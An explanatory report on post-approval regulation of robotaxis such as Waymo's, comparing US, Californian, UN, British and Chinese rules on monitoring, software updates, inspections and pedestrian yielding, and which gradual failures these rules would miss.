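Waymo said it would tell its cars about area-wide power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The cars should then ask for confirmation less often and cause fewer jams, but people would also check fewer of their decisions at crossings where pedestrians have no signal. The company should first show that its cars yield well there without help. Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for such emergencies. Her proposal would keep the human check but would mean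 paying people who are rarely busy.

Large events, like power cuts, can affect many cars at once. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power. The city now uses electronic fences to keep robotaxis out of large events.

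### What the law requires after approval

The table shows the main legal duties as of late November 2026. "Inspection" means a regular check of each car by someone outside the company.

| | Monitoring in service | Approval of updates | Inspection | Yielding to pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Crash reports since 2021; current version since 16 June 2025 | No | No | No federal standard |
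| California | Police notices since 1 July 2026; targeted restrictions under rules adopted on 28 April 2026 | Not for each release | Not for ordinary cars | State traffic law |
| UN Regulation 185 | Continuous monitoring by the maker, expected from January 2027 | Under a separate regulation, in force since 2021 | Left to each country | Traffic rules, and at least the safety of a competent human driver |
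| United Kingdom | In the 2024 Act; main scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Under the UN rules it applies | Yearly from a car's third year, mainly for mechanical faults | Low risk of breaking traffic law |
| China | Detailed national standard still in preparation in June 2026 | Yes, for automated driving, since 2021 | Yes, for ordinary cars | National traffic law |

None of these appears to set a testable minimum yielding rate, such as 95 out of 100 pedestrians at a marked crosswalk.

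#### The United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and federal regulators mostly act after something goes wrong. Companies must report a crash within five days of learning of it if an automated driving system was driving and the car struck a pedestrian or cyclist, even if nobody was hurt. The same deadline applies if someone died or went to the hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle needed towing (NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). Companies have until the following month to report minor damage.

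Counting every strike makes a change easier to spot, because most reported collisions between these cars and pedestrians are too slight for a police report, and including them gives several times as many events. But the count leaves out near misses and cases where a car leaves someone stranded at the kerb. Companies still don't have to report their mileage, so a rise in strikes may only mean that the cars drove farther.

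If NHTSA finds a defect, it can seek a recall and later check whether the repair worked, as it is now doing with Waymo's school-bus software. It doesn't approve software updates before companies release them.

A separate federal standard, issued in 2024, would require new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. It gave most makers until September 2029. Carmakers challenged it in court, and NHTSA spent the first half of 2026 pursuing regulatory relief for manufacturers, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), so that deadline is uncertain. The standard covers only new cars and doesn't require retesting as they age.

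California can act faster. Its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules in April 2026 that let it restrict part of a company's service for public safety, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The freeway ban of 11 November is one such restriction. It has no end date, and Waymo rightly has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it can return. But the ban came only after almost six months of repeated incidents, counting from the first ones on Bay Area freeways in May.

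#### The United Nations

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving, which don't cover driver assistance. One version, Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's approvals, including the United Kingdom, Japan and EU members. The other covers the United States, Canada and China, which don't take part in that recognition. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory of this second version starts its own process to adopt all or part of it, and can decline with written notice. The United States doesn't appear to have adopted it so far.

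Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. In *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), WAM expected it to take effect within about a month of the vote, but the United Nations (2026) treaty notice of 30 July gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027.

The regulation requires makers to run an audited safety system for as long as the cars are in use, monitor how the cars perform on the road, and report what they find. They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the regulation relies more on these requirements than on strict pass-fail tests. This suits a machine that changes every few weeks, since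 a single test would soon be out of date. The drawback is that the maker chooses much of what to measure. If it doesn't track how often its cars leave people waiting at crosswalks, an auditor has to think to ask about it.

Regulation 156 covers software updates. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the maker needs an audited process for managing updates and has to go back to the approval authority if one changes something the authority approved. The rule's effect depends largely on which updates count as such a change, and a maker may not foresee an update's effects. Waymo's engineers presumably saw no connection between the August 2025 release and school buses until the cars began to pass them.

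#### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires a self-driving car to be able to travel safely and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The company behind the car stays responsible for how it drives, the government has to monitor the cars' general performance, and regulators can fine a company or suspend its authorisation. The Act is probably the most complete of these schemes on paper, but the government planned to put the main part into effect only in the second half of 2027, so its main protections don't apply yet.

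British cars also need a yearly roadworthiness test from their third year. It covers tyres and brakes and would catch much of the mechanical wear described above, but it doesn't check whether a lidar unit points straight ahead or whether the software still detects a child at dusk.

Since 2021, China's industry ministry has barred carmakers from adding or changing automated-driving functions through software updates without approval. This is the strictest update rule in this comparison, although outsiders can't easily tell how closely officials examine each update. In June 2026 the ministry was still preparing mandatory national standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, based on the UN rules but more detailed, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

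### Which failures would go unnoticed

These duties work best for exposing faults that make cars hit people or visibly break the law. They would probably also reveal that a company had started driving on a new kind of road too early, though in California that took months of incidents.

Gradual deterioration in individual cars is much easier to miss. Arizona and California, where Waymo drives most, don't require regular safety inspections of ordinary cars, so the condition of Waymo's tyres, brakes and sensors there depends on the company's own maintenance. Waymo has a strong incentive to do it well, but a small competitor short of money would have less of one, and a private owner might not know that anything was wrong.

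An inspector could find the worst cars cheaply by having each one drive towards a soft dummy repeatedly. If a worn car fails to stop in one run out of ten, 22 runs give a 90% chance of catching it. If it fails in one run out of 10,000, it will almost certainly pass. An annual test could therefore take the broken cars off the road, but only data from the whole fleet could show that every car had become slightly worse.

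Crash reports would also miss a decline in yielding, and police can issue a notice only if an officer is watching. Under the UN and British rules, regulators could detect such a decline by requiring makers to report how often their cars yield, broken down by city, weather and car age. Work on amending Regulation 185 has begun, but GlobalAutoRegs lists January 2029 as the deadline for the final drafts.
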